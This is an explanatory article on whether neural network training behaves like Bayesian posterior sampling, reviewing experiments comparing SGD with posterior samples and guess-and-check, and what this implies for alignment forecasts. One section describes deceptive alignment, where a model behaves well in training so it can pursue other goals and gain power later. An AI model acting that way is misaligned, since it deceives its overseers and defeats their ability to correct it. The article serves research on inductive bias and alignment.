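# When the Bayesian picture of neural network training misleads reasoning about AI alignment

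## What it means to treat training as Bayesian inference

The Bayesian picture of training is the view that a trained neural network is roughly a random draw from a probability distribution called the posterior. The posterior weights every possible setting of the network's parameters by how probable it was before training and how well it fits the data. If the view is right, training will probably produce whichever kind of solution accounts for most of the settings that fit the data. AI alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to try to do what people want, use the picture to predict what goals or behaviour training will produce. Its strict form, the Bayesian idealisation, holds that training produces each network with exactly the probability the posterior gives it. Most of the dispute is about how well this approximates real training, and for which purposes.

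A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights, which determine its output for a given input, such as an image or a stretch of text. Training starts from random weights and changes them to lower the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on a set of training examples. The rule for changing the weights is called an optimizer. The standard optimizer is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step, it takes a small random batch of examples, computes the gradient, which describes how the loss on that batch changes with each weight, and moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Adam, a popular variant, uses running averages of recent gradients to give each weight its own step size.

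Neural networks often have far more weights than they need to fit their training data, so many settings of the weights fit that data equally well but give different outputs on other inputs. Limited capacity does not keep a network from learning nonsense, since the same networks that learn to classify images can also memorise images with random labels, as Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) recall in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. Yet when trained on correct labels, these networks generalise, meaning they give mostly right answers on examples from outside the training set. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one solution over another that fits the training data equally well, and the Bayesian picture is a proposal about where that bias comes from.

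### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayesian inference starts from a prior, p(w), which gives a probability to each setting w of the weights before any data come in. For a neural network the natural choice is the distribution that supplies the random starting weights, usually a bell curve or a uniform range. The likelihood, p(D | w), is the probability that a network with weights w gives to the training data D. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior:

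p(w | D) = p(D | w) × p(w) / p(D)

Here p(D) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Many loss functions used in training are negative log-likelihoods. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, use this to write the posterior as proportional to p(w) × exp(−L(w)), where L(w) is the loss. If two settings of w have the same prior density and one has a total loss lower by 2, its posterior density is e², or about 7.4, times that of the other. This assumes a temperature of 1, where the temperature is a number that sharpens or flattens the posterior. If two settings have equal losses, any difference in their posterior densities comes from the prior.

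Weights are an awkward unit for asking what a network will do, because many settings compute the same function. Swap two internal units together with all their connections, and every output stays as it was. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, therefore work with the parameter-function map, M, which takes each setting of the weights to the function it computes. The map turns a prior over weights into a prior over functions:

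P(f) = ∫ 1[M(w) = f] p(w) dw

The bracket equals 1 where the weights w compute f and 0 everywhere else, so P(f) is the chance that random weights compute f. One can think of it as f's share of weight space. Suppose now that the labels in the training set S contain no errors. The likelihood P(S | f) is then 1 if f gets every example right and 0 if it does not, and Bayes' rule becomes very simple:

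P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S) if f fits S, and 0 otherwise

P(S) is the combined share of all the functions that fit.

For example, suppose the training set contains red circles labelled A and blue squares labelled B, and the network can compute only four functions.

| Function | Share of weight space | Fits the data? | Posterior probability | Answer on a red square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer A | 50% | No | 0% | A |
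| Colour rule: red is A, blue is B | 30% | Yes | 75% | A |
| Shape rule: circle is A, square is B | 10% | Yes | 25% | B |
| Reversed colour rule: red is B, blue is A | 10% | No | 0% | B |

The data rule out two functions that together held 60% of weight space. Rescaling the remaining 40% to 100% raises the colour rule from 30% to 75% and the shape rule from 10% to 25%, so the odds between them stay at three to one. Error-free data can eliminate functions but cannot shift the odds between those that fit, so a thousand more red circles would not change the odds between colour and shape. In this picture, everything that favours colour over shape was already in the architecture and the distribution of starting weights before training began.

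In real networks, some functions take up a far larger share of the possible weight settings than others. Valle Pérez and colleagues took a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units each and a single yes-or-no output. The inputs can form 128 patterns, so there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38. They drew up to ten billion random settings of the weights and counted how often each function turned up. Some came up again and again, whereas with equal shares practically none would have turned up twice. A curve fitted to the counts implied that the functions' probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. The frequent functions were simple, meaning that a compression algorithm could greatly shorten the list of their 128 outputs.

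Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, trained networks on 64 of the 128 patterns in the same kind of problem. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picks among them with equal probability does no better than chance on the other 64 patterns. Networks do much better than chance when the target is simple. Mingard and colleagues also varied the prior. In one type of network, a wider spread of starting weights weakened the bias towards simple functions, and networks trained from those weights generalised much worse on simple targets. This is good evidence that the prior matters, but it does not cleanly separate the prior's effect from the optimizer's, because the starting distribution also determines where SGD begins.

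### Guess and check

A procedure called guess and check, which statisticians know as rejection sampling, samples this posterior exactly without using gradients. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) describes it in four steps: fix a small tolerance, draw random weights without looking at the training data, compute the training loss, and return the weights if the loss is within the tolerance or else draw again. For error-free labels, the last test becomes whether the weights make no training errors. Buzaglo and colleagues use the same procedure in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024) to define a draw from the posterior. In the invented example, it would need two and a half draws on average and would return the colour rule three times out of four.

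Outside toy problems, guess and check needs far too many draws. A function that answers by coin flip matches n two-way labels with probability 1/2^n, which for 100 labels is about one in 10^30. Networks have a bias that can improve these odds, but not by enough to make the method practical. Scherlis and Belrose estimated the chance that random weights would behave almost exactly like a trained language model with 31 million weights, tiny by current standards, at one in 10^360,000,000. Guess and check is mostly useful as a definition and as a subject for theorems.

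Theorems show that the sampler can generalise well. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) studies weights drawn uniformly from all those that fit the data, which it calls the "dumbest possible" learning rule because it ignores simplicity altogether. If a small network of width w and depth d could explain the data, and the network in use is larger, with width W and depth D, then the error on new examples shrinks roughly as w × d × W × D / n, where n is the number of training examples. This happens because the small network can be built into the large one in an enormous number of ways, and these copies take up far more of weight space than the fits that generalise badly. Bad fits still exist, but random draws seldom hit them. *Neural Redshift* (Teney et al., 2024) makes the same point about earlier experiments with guess and check. These results do not settle whether SGD behaves like such draws.

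### Three readings of the idealisation

The claim that training is approximately Bayesian can mean at least three things, and people who argue about it do not always mean the same one.

On the weight reading, training samples weights from the posterior. Valle Pérez and colleagues came close to assuming this openly when they applied a learning-theory bound to trained networks, on the informal premise that SGD "samples the zero-error region close to uniformly". Scherlis and Belrose call the claim the strong volume hypothesis and think it is probably false for real networks, although they keep it as an aid to intuition. One of their reasons applies even to a bowl-shaped loss that is steeper in some directions than in others. Plain gradient descent shrinks the spread of the weights exponentially fast in the steep directions and slowly in the shallow ones. If the curvatures are 4 and 1, a posterior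 would, ignoring the prior, be twice as wide in the shallow direction as in the steep one. Gradient descent without noise, started from an even spread and run for two units of time, makes the spread about 400 times as wide in the shallow direction, and the ratio keeps growing.

Under the function reading, training arrives at each function f with probability close to P(f | S), by whatever route. This reading leaves out the claim about individual weights. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues test the function reading experimentally. They define P_SGD(f | S) as the probability that SGD, started from random weights and stopped once it makes no training errors, ends at f. They compare the two probabilities function by function and report close agreement on small image and text tasks.

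On the basin reading, training picks a basin, a connected region of weight space with low training loss, with probability proportional to its volume under the prior. Scherlis and Belrose find this more realistic because it allows the optimizer to distort the distribution inside each basin. The reading is closely related to the volume hypothesis, which holds that networks generalise because the basins that generalise well are much larger, so SGD is more likely to land in them. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes this hypothesis as an alternative to explanations that credit the bias of SGD.

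The weight reading is the strongest. If it held, training would also reach each function with its posterior probability, and would choose among equally low-loss basins by their volume. Neither consequence implies the weight reading. An optimizer could find the colour rule with its exact posterior probability of three in four, yet always arrive at the same small corner of the weight space that computes it. The two weaker readings don't imply each other either, because one basin can contain many functions and one function can appear in many basins. Predicting behaviour depends on the function reading, so showing that SGD fails to sample weights correctly does not refute the arguments that alignment researchers base on the Bayesian picture.

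### One network and the average of all networks

Statisticians who use Bayesian methods on neural networks usually want something other than a single draw. They want the posterior predictive, the average prediction of all networks weighted by the posterior:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Wilson and Izmailov (2020) argue in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* that averaging predictions over the posterior distinguishes a Bayesian approach. They describe ordinary training as a crude substitute that puts all the probability on one setting of the weights, the peak of the posterior. The peak also differs from a random draw from the posterior, because it can lie in a narrow region that generalises poorly while most of the probability sits in broad regions that generalise well.

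In the invented example, the posterior predictive for a red square gives A a probability of 75% and B 25%. Each network drawn from the posterior always gives the same answer for a red square, which is A for three quarters of the draws and B for the rest. If B were the dangerous answer, the average would look like mild doubt, but a developer who trained and released one network would have a one in four chance of releasing a system that gives the dangerous answer every time it sees a red square. We can therefore conclude rather little about the one network that people use from a theorem or an experiment about the quality of the average.

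### Why alignment researchers use the picture

Two networks can perform equally well on the training set but compute their answers in different ways, and so behave differently on new kinds of input. From this, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) conclude in their position paper *You Are What You Eat* that standard testing cannot give enough assurance about widely deployed, generally capable systems.

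In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger applies this point to scheming, or deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training in order to gain power later for other goals. Such a model and a sincerely well-behaved one look the same throughout training, so only inductive bias can determine which one training produces. Hubinger illustrates this with the colours and shapes used in the table above. A classifier is trained on two kinds of shape, each with its own colour, and then tested with the colours swapped. Hubinger reports that the network always turns out to have learned colour. Since both rules fit the training data perfectly, something about the learner must favour colour.

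Forecasting such outcomes requires a rule for predicting which solution that fits the data training will find. The Bayesian picture offers one that is unusually easy to reason with, because one can ignore the optimizer and ask which solutions take up more of weight space. Hubinger cites the comparisons by Mingard and colleagues as support for a scenario in which the details of how gradient descent reached a solution mostly do not matter. He leaned slightly towards that scenario but stressed how poorly anyone understands inductive bias. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also reason from the posterior, but warn that SGD does not necessarily find the weights with the highest posterior probability.

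The picture can mislead such a forecast by giving the wrong odds between solutions. Scherlis and Belrose supply a useful piece of bookkeeping here. For any two regions A and B of weight space,

P(A) / P(B) = (volume of A / volume of B) × (density in A / density in B)

where P is the probability that training ends in a region, volume is the region's share of the prior, and density is the average factor by which training has raised or lowered the probability of the weights inside it. The equation is true of every optimizer. The weight reading adds that the density ratio is 1 whenever the two regions have equal loss. Scherlis and Belrose endorse a weaker claim, for suitable choices of region: the volume ratio still outweighs the density ratio at the end of training. Suppose the optimizer concentrates on the shape rule six times as densely as on the colour rule. The odds of three to one for colour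 become two to one for shape. Depending on which rule the developer wanted, a forecast from volume alone would then have been too gloomy or too cheerful.

An optimizer's biases matter more when the candidate functions have similar posterior probabilities. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues found that the posterior probabilities of functions with no training errors can differ by hundreds of orders of magnitude. If a good classifier is that much more probable than a terrible one, almost no optimizer bias would reverse the result. The Bayesian picture could therefore explain very well why networks generalise at all. But alignment depends on which of two capable solutions training finds, and the picture could still be useless for predicting that when their posterior probabilities are similar.

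The way researchers test the picture creates a second risk. To count functions, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues treat two networks as computing the same function if they give the same labels on a small test set, usually 100 examples from the same dataset as the training examples. In the invented example, every test image would be a red circle or a blue square, so the colour rule and the shape rule would agree on all of them and count as one function. Even perfect agreement between P_SGD(f | S) and P(f | S) would therefore not show how often training picks each rule. The rules differ only on red squares and blue circles, which would appear after a distribution shift, a change between the inputs a network was trained on and those it meets later.

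## Comparing trained networks with posterior samples

The main direct evidence for the function reading comes from *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (preprint 2020, journal version 2021). Mingard and colleagues trained the same network up to a million times from different random starting weights and counted how often each function resulted. They then drew functions from an approximation to the posterior and counted again. The two counts mostly agreed, whereas a large difference would have meant that SGD is itself an important source of inductive bias.

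### How the comparison works

The central experiment used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Mingard and colleagues reduced the task to two labels, even and odd, and used 10,000 images for training and 100 for testing. Their network had two hidden layers of 1,024 units each and was fully connected, meaning that each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. As before, a function is the string of labels that a network gives to the test images, so there are 2^100 possible functions, about 1.3 × 10^30.

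They estimated P_SGD(f | S) as the fraction of a million training runs that ended at f, excluding runs that never reached zero training error.

The posterior was harder, because guess and check would never finish. Mingard and colleagues replaced the network with a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions in which the outputs for any finite set of inputs jointly follow a bell curve. A network with random weights approaches a Gaussian process as its layers get wider, because each output is a sum of more and more small contributions. In the limit, the architecture matters only through its kernel, k(x, x′), a formula for how strongly the outputs for two inputs vary together. Fitting the training data then takes only linear algebra. If y lists the training labels, coded as −1 and +1, the average output for a test image x* is

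μ(x*) = k(x*, X)ᵀ (G + s²I)⁻¹ y

Here k(x*, X) lists the kernel values between the test image and each training image, G holds the values for every pair of training images, I is the identity matrix, and s² is a small constant that lets outputs miss their targets slightly (Mingard and colleagues set it to 0.002). A similar formula gives the spread around the average. Each posterior sample is drawn without gradient descent, by picking all 100 test outputs at random from the bell curve with this average and spread. Positive outputs count as one label and the rest as the other.

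Some earlier evidence suggested that real networks are wide enough for a Gaussian process to approximate them well. Valle Pérez and colleagues had drawn ten million random parameter settings of a network with two hidden layers of 784 units and recorded how each setting labelled ten MNIST images. The labelings occurred with almost the same frequencies in the corresponding Gaussian process. This comparison tested the prior on ten images, but not the posterior after 10,000 training examples.

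The formula above requires a squared-error loss. Classifiers more often use cross-entropy, which penalises a network according to the probability it assigns to the right label. For that loss, Mingard and colleagues needed a second approximation, expectation propagation. It tends to underestimate probabilities, so they multiplied its results by a constant to make them add up to one. The constant was 3.59 for the digit network but about 115,000 for a network trained on film reviews. Multiplying by a constant doesn't change the relative probabilities of functions, so the cross-entropy results are better evidence about these than about absolute probabilities.

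### A million networks that label digits

With squared-error loss, the networks trained by SGD mislabelled 1.88% of the test images on average, and the posterior samples 1.61%. The same few tens of functions, out of about 10^30, accounted for 90% of the probability under both SGD and the posterior. Mingard (2025) notes in the doctoral thesis *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* that one function, which gets a single image wrong, made up about half of each total. For functions common enough to measure, the two probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The two samples shared 913 functions, which accounted for 99.96% of the posterior probability and 97.70% of the SGD probability.

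A factor of ten is small compared with the range of probabilities involved. Over half of all possible strings contain between 47 and 53 errors, and only about one in 10^25 contains three or fewer. The posterior favours accurate functions despite their rarity, even without SGD, which would be hard to explain if the bias towards them came mainly from SGD.

Still, agreement on 913 shared functions is a less demanding test than 913 independent comparisons would be. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different images were nearly independent, so the probability of a whole string is close to the product of the error rates for each image. If networks get one digit wrong half the time and another 2% of the time, they get both wrong about 1% of the time. A few hard images accounted for most of the errors. If SGD and the posterior agree on how hard those images are, they will also roughly agree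 on the probabilities of hundreds of functions. The experiment therefore supplies at most 100 separate comparisons, and only a handful affect the result much.

### The neural tangent kernel and other optimizers

Different methods don't automatically agree on hard digits, though. Mingard and colleagues ran the same test on the neural tangent kernel, a theory of gradient descent for infinitely wide networks and infinitely small steps. In that limit, each weight moves so little that the output changes linearly with the weights, and training reduces to another kernel calculation. The resulting functions had an average error of 1.69%, between the figures for the posterior and SGD. But even with ten million samples, these functions covered only 77.5% of the posterior probability and 65.8% of the SGD probability. Mingard and colleagues point out two accurate functions that SGD reached roughly 5%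 of the time but that had a probability of less than one in 100,000 under the tangent kernel.

So a posterior that involves no gradient descent was better than a theory of gradient descent at predicting which functions SGD finds. This is evidence for the Bayesian picture, and it also shows that a procedure's average error rate is a poor guide to which functions it finds.

Mingard and colleagues also varied the optimizer, the architecture and the data. They trained the digit network with Adam and three related optimizers, Adagrad, Adadelta and RMSprop, using cross-entropy and batches of 128 images. The function probabilities correlated well with the posterior in all four cases. The average errors were 2.20% for Adam, 2.63% for Adagrad, 1.23% for Adadelta and 1.02% for RMSprop. The posterior is the same for all four, so it cannot explain why the highest error is more than twice the lowest.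 Batch size had a similarly large effect. Adam's error rose from 1.13% with batches of 32 to 2.67% with batches of 512, and a fourfold increase in the step size then lowered it to 2.14%. With squared-error loss, larger batches helped instead.

Mingard and colleagues call such differences second-order. That is fair when explaining why networks generalise at all, but not when predicting which of two accurate functions training will produce. Later work on optimisers has found larger differences.

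Convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, gave similar results on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. When Mingard and colleagues added max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest filter response in each small patch, the most accurate function became more probable both in the posterior and among networks trained with Adam. In a squared-error version of this test, training and posterior sampling both produced the same function more than 99% of the time. Because one function dominated, this comparison provides little information about the others.

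Some of the other squared-error experiments matched less well. The LSTM in the table is a network that reads text in order while updating a memory, and it classified film reviews as positive or negative. The ionosphere data are a small set of measurements of the upper atmosphere. "Shared functions" are those that appeared in both samples.

| Task and network | Optimizer | Optimizer probability on shared functions | Posterior probability on shared functions |
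|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected, 10,000 examples | SGD | 97.7% | 99.96% |
| Ionosphere, fully connected, 301 examples | Adam | 99.8% | 43.1% |
| Film reviews, LSTM, 45,000 examples | Adadelta | 77.0% | 54.1% |
| Digits, fully connected, 20% of training labels randomised | SGD | 24.3% | 99.3% |

The film-review figures come from only 2,200 training runs and 26,000 posterior draws, so many functions probably appear in only one of the two samples by chance. The last three rows also use smaller test sets, and so shorter strings. Even so, functions are missing from both kinds of sample. On the ionosphere data, more than half of the posterior probability was on functions that Adam never produced. With randomised labels, three quarters of the SGD probability was on functions that never appeared in the posterior sample.

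### Why the posterior favours accurate functions

The explanation that this research group offers for these results starts from simplicity. Valle Pérez and colleagues had argued in 2018, from a general theorem about maps from inputs to outputs, that the prior probability of a function obeys

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

K(f) approximates the function's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that reproduces it. The numbers a and b depend on the network but not on the function. If a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the upper bound on the probability. The formula gives only an upper bound, which would also hold for a network that favoured no function over any other. The evidence that networks are biased came from sampling, in the experiment on seven yes-or-no inputs and a similar one in which a four-layer convolutional network labelled 1,000 small colour photographs.

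Valle Pérez and colleagues also made a first, small comparison between training and the posterior, using the seven-input network and a single target function. They trained with Adam and another variant of SGD because plain SGD failed to fit the training data. They found that the probabilities agreed closely, with some scatter, and said that the question needed much more work. It was studied further in the larger experiment of 2020.

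*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025), the *Nature Communications* version of the preprint on starting weights, clarifies why a bias towards simplicity has to be so strong. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a probability of about 2^(−K), the two factors cancel, and a random network is about as likely to compute a simple function as a complex one. The training data can then determine which level of complexity is favoured. A slightly weaker bias upsets this balance. If each function's probability falls only as 2^(−0.9K), functions of complexity 120 are together about a thousand times (2^10) as probable as those of complexity 20, although each simple function is still far more probable than each complex one.

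Mingard and colleagues trained the networks with a weaker bias using the tanh activation, a smooth S-shaped response for each unit, and a wide spread of starting weights. Beyond a certain spread, such networks enter a chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. At the widest setting, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but complex functions were so numerous that together they held most of the prior probability. SGD did not make up for the prior's weaker bias.

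They also predicted how complex the trained networks' functions would be. For each level of complexity, they multiplied its prior probability by the chance that the most accurate functions at that level would fit a random training set. The predictions closely matched SGD's results across targets, training-set sizes and both types of network. This is good evidence that the prior has a large influence on what SGD learns, but the predictions only distinguish functions by their complexity. Two equally complex functions could still behave very differently on unfamiliar inputs.

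A later experiment in Mingard's thesis complicates the account of weak priors. In a five-layer tanh network with a wide spread of starting weights, individual posterior samples mislabelled 41% of the test digits, whereas networks trained with Adam mislabelled 9.8%. A majority vote over many posterior samples would have had an error of about 10%. The trained networks therefore behaved much more like the posterior predictive, the average of all networks, than like a draw from the posterior. Using such a draw to predict a single trained network's error would have given a figure about four times too high. Mingard attributes the difference to gradient descent learning the strongest patterns in the data first and letting the random component of the starting weights fade, while each posterior sample keeps all of its noise.

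### Where the match breaks down

Mingard and colleagues give an informal argument, similar to the volume hypothesis, for why SGD would resemble the posterior. If one function's basin is many orders of magnitude larger than another's, SGD will probably also flow into it from more starting points. They compare this to evolution, where a search often reaches common structures first because there are so many ways to produce them. They acknowledge that the argument requires differences in basin size large enough to overwhelm every other influence on training.

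The experiment with randomised labels tested this condition. Randomising a fifth of the training labels spread the posterior probability over many more functions, and the agreement worsened. SGD's average error was 13.4%, against 5.8% for the posterior samples. Agreement was also weaker when there was little data. With 1,000 training images instead of 10,000, the functions in the posterior sample covered only about 40% of the probability for Adagrad.

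Harder images caused a different kind of failure. In the thesis, Mingard applied the comparison to a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs of animals and vehicles. The trained networks and the Gaussian process had similar overall accuracy but got different images right. The Gaussian process mislabelled two images about 75% of the time, while the trained networks mislabelled them only about 5% of the time. Mingard concluded that the two distributions must be fundamentally different, and titled the section "Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Depends on the neural network".

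Mingard attributes the difference to feature learning, in which training changes the hidden layers and therefore the features that the final layer can combine. The close match in the earlier experiments depends on all the weights before the last layer staying near their starting values, as they tend to in very wide networks. Ordinary training often relies on changing those weights. In one of Mingard's examples, a five-layer convolutional network could fit MNIST with a final layer of only 20 units when SGD trained every layer, but needed about 1,000 when the earlier layers were frozen at their random starting values. Mingard and colleagues are similarly cautious about large models in the *Nature Communications* paper, where they write that much of the recent progress in systems such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the optimizer introduces.

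The CIFAR-10 result does not cleanly refute the Bayesian picture, because the Gaussian process differs from the trained network in two ways. It involves no gradient descent, and it has infinitely many units per layer. A network of ordinary width has its own posterior, whose samples must fit the data with a limited set of hidden units and may therefore contain learned features too. The mismatch could be between SGD and that posterior, or between that posterior and the Gaussian process. Similarly, the successes on MNIST show only that SGD on wide networks resembles the infinite-width posterior.

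Telling these explanations apart requires random sampling at the network's actual width. Mingard and colleagues did this only for the seven-input network. There, SGD's probabilities were of the same order as those from exact guess and check, although SGD with cross-entropy loss made the most probable function about twice as likely.

### Rare functions and costly behaviour

The size of the test set limits what any of these comparisons can detect. Mingard and colleagues estimate that doubling the number of test images roughly squares the number of training runs needed, so going from 100 images to 200 would raise it from about a million to about 10^12. A test set of 100 images is also unlikely to include rare inputs. If a network behaves normally except on one input in a million, a random test set of that size would include such an input only about once in 10,000 tries.

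A second limit is that some functions differ on the test images but are too rare for training runs to measure their probability. If SGD reaches a function once in a billion runs, a million runs have a one in a thousand chance of producing it. Mingard and colleagues used the Gaussian process to calculate the probability of such functions, and showed that the posterior falls steeply as the number of errors rises. They could only conjecture that the same holds for SGD.

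Even among the observed functions, the agreement is too loose for some purposes. Two functions might have posterior probabilities of 3% and 1%. If each SGD probability can differ from the posterior by up to a factor of ten, the first could be anywhere from 0.3% to 30% and the second from 0.1% to 10%. The odds between them, three to one in the posterior, could then be as high as 300 to one or as low as three to 100 under SGD. On a graph that spans thirty orders of magnitude, any of these SGD probabilities would look close to the posterior.

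The remaining 2.3% of SGD probability represents about 23,000 of the million training runs, all of which ended at functions missing from the million posterior samples. If SGD and the posterior were the same distribution, chance would make each sample miss about as much of the other, because the two samples were equally large. But the functions that SGD missed held only 0.04% of the posterior probability, nearly sixty times less. SGD therefore reaches some functions far more often than posterior sampling does.

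This hardly matters for average accuracy, since most of those 23,000 networks probably just misread an extra digit or two, but it does matter for behaviour that is rare and very harmful. Suppose a developer has a description of some dangerous behaviour and finds no case of it in a million posterior samples. Its posterior probability is then below about three in a million, with 95% confidence. If the behaviour would cause a billion dollars of damage, the expected loss from releasing one network is at most $3,000. But if training puts 2.3% of its probability on functions outside the posterior sample, and all of them have the dangerous behaviour, the expected loss is $23 million. So even when the posterior sample covers 97.7% of the training probability, a forecast about the rest could be wrong by a factor of several thousand. This is a worst case, and nothing about classifying even and odd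 digits suggests that the missed functions are dangerous.

Posterior samples can also overstate the chance that training produces a dangerous behaviour. Mingard summarises the results on small networks as showing that the optimizer's probabilities are roughly the posterior's raised to a power of one or a little more. A power above one exaggerates the preference for functions that are already common. With a power of 1.2, for example, posterior odds of 1,000 to one against a function become about 4,000 to one. On the ionosphere data, Adam missed functions that held more than half of the posterior probability. If any of those functions had been dangerous, counting posterior samples would have led to a warning about behaviour that training seldom or never produced.

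## Random sampling without gradient descent

The posterior samples in the digit experiment came from an infinitely wide approximation of the network. Guess and check samples the actual network by drawing random weights and keeping those that fit the training data. It uses no gradients, so if the resulting networks generalise, the reason must lie in the architecture and the prior over weights. It is therefore the most direct test of the volume hypothesis, which explains generalisation by the size of the good basins. If these networks do as well on new examples as networks trained with SGD, generalisation does not require a helpful bias from SGD. If SGD does clearly better, that counts against the hypothesis. Equal accuracy would not prove that both methods find the same functions, since the tangent kernel came close to SGD's error rate while missing many of the functions SGD finds.

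### A tie that depended on the starting weights

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) put forward the volume hypothesis under that name in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network, to tell apart two classes of image from MNIST or CIFAR-10. They ran guess and check, drawing every weight uniformly between −1 and 1. With very few training images, they found that the resulting networks, and networks from another search method that computes no gradients, had test accuracy comparable to that of networks trained with SGD.

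Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison with 2,000 networks per method, each fitting 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. Starting from weights between −1 and 1, as in the original experiment, SGD labelled 83.6% of new images correctly, against 82.8% for guess and check. When SGD started from the smaller weights that practitioners normally use, its accuracy rose to 96.3%, while the accuracy of guess and check did not change.

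Large starting weights hamper SGD because they produce large outputs. Once the network labels every training image correctly, large outputs mean high confidence, so the cross-entropy loss drops close to zero and the gradients become too small to move the weights much further. The scale of the weights doesn't affect guess and check, because multiplying all the weights in a layer of these networks by the same positive number scales the outputs without changing any label.

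This result is hard to explain on the function reading of the Bayesian picture. The scale of the weights doesn't affect how often random weights produce each labelling, so the posterior over labellings, conditioned only on getting the training labels right, is the same at every scale. Yet SGD's accuracy changed by almost 13 percentage points when the scale changed. A defender of the picture could reply that SGD minimises cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the network grows more confident even after it makes no training errors, whereas guess and check stops at zero errors. Some of SGD's advantage would then come from the loss rather than the optimizer.

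Peleg and Hein have evidence that this reply explains only part of the gap. They compared networks by a normalised loss that reflects the margin, which is roughly how much an image can change before the network labels it differently. Networks fully trained with SGD had much larger margins than those found by guess and check. But networks trained with SGD for only one pass through the data had margins similar to the guess-and-check networks, and among networks with similar margins, the SGD ones still labelled new images better. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess and check had already found, and it improved almost all of them. SGD therefore favours networks that generalise unusually well over typical networks that fit the data, at least when there are only 16 training images.

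### Width and depth

Trained networks usually generalise better as they get wider, and random sampling can help to show whether the architecture or SGD is responsible. Chiang and colleagues compared networks of different widths at equal loss, after dividing the outputs by a measure of the size of the weights, and concluded that widening a network enlarges the region of good solutions. Peleg and Hein found that the trend reverses if the outputs are divided instead by how steeply they change with the input, so they based their own conclusions on plain test accuracy.

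Peleg and Hein tested three architectures with training sets of up to 32 digit images or 24 colour photographs. Wider networks generalised better when trained with SGD. When weights were sampled at random, they fitted the training data about equally often at every width, and those that fitted generalised about equally well. Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the benefit of width to SGD. The narrowest network generalised much better when they trained it on 400 images, so good weights exist in narrow networks too, but SGD did not find them from a few images.

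Depth had the opposite effect. As Peleg and Hein added layers, random fits got worse, and SGD's networks got worse or stayed level. Random weights also fitted the training data less often in deeper networks, which suggests that deeper networks compute more complex functions. Because both methods responded similarly, Peleg and Hein attribute the harm to the architecture, though they expect depth to help when data are plentiful.

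In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) prove nearly the reverse for a simpler kind of network. They study matrix factorisation, in which a learner must recover a table of numbers from incomplete measurements. The learner represents the table as a product of weight matrices, one per layer, with or without a nonlinear activation. They prove that guess and check generalises worse as the layers get wider, and that gradient descent does better in this setting. They also prove that guess and check improves with depth.

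An invented example shows why width can hurt. Suppose a two-by-two table has 2 and 4 in its top row and 3 at the bottom left. In a two-layer network with one hidden unit, each entry is a number for its row times a number for its column, so the missing entry must be 3 × 4 / 2 = 6. With many hidden units, each entry is a sum of many independent random products. The four entries then behave like independent draws from a bell curve, so the three known entries give no information about the fourth. Randomly sampling a network that fits the known entries therefore fills in the missing one with a random value.

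Greater depth can help random sampling fill in a table's missing entries. Multiplying many random matrices together stretches one direction far more than the others, so each entry of the product is approximately one number for its row times one number for its column. If the true table has that pattern, a random product that fits the known entries will probably come close to the missing ones. The benefit of depth therefore depends on the true table sharing this pattern.

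*Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) found that random fits got better with depth and worse with width, as in the theorem. But Pakman and colleagues found that wider networks almost always gave better random fits and that depth had mixed effects. So the volume hypothesis gives no general rule about size, and whether a larger network has a better posterior depends on the architecture and the task.

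### How to count networks by their accuracy

Guess and check takes too much compute with more than a few dozen training images. The Wang-Landau algorithm, which physicists developed to count the states of a material at each energy, avoids this problem by estimating how many weight settings reach each accuracy.

Pakman and colleagues apply it to networks in which every weight is either +1 or −1. Their base network has a convolutional layer with six filters, a fully connected layer of 64 units and an output layer of 10, with 75,958 weights in all. The number of possible networks is therefore finite, though enormous, at 2^75,958. Let g(A, Q) be the number of networks with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. The algorithm starts by treating all these numbers as equal, picks a network, and repeats four steps:

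1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, typically between three and nine.
2. Measure the training and test accuracy of the new network, A′ and Q′.
3. Move to the new network with probability min(1, g(A, Q) / g(A′, Q′)), using the current estimates of g, and otherwise stay put.
4. Multiply the estimate of g for the current pair of accuracies by a factor f, which starts at about 2.718, and add one to the count of visits to that pair.

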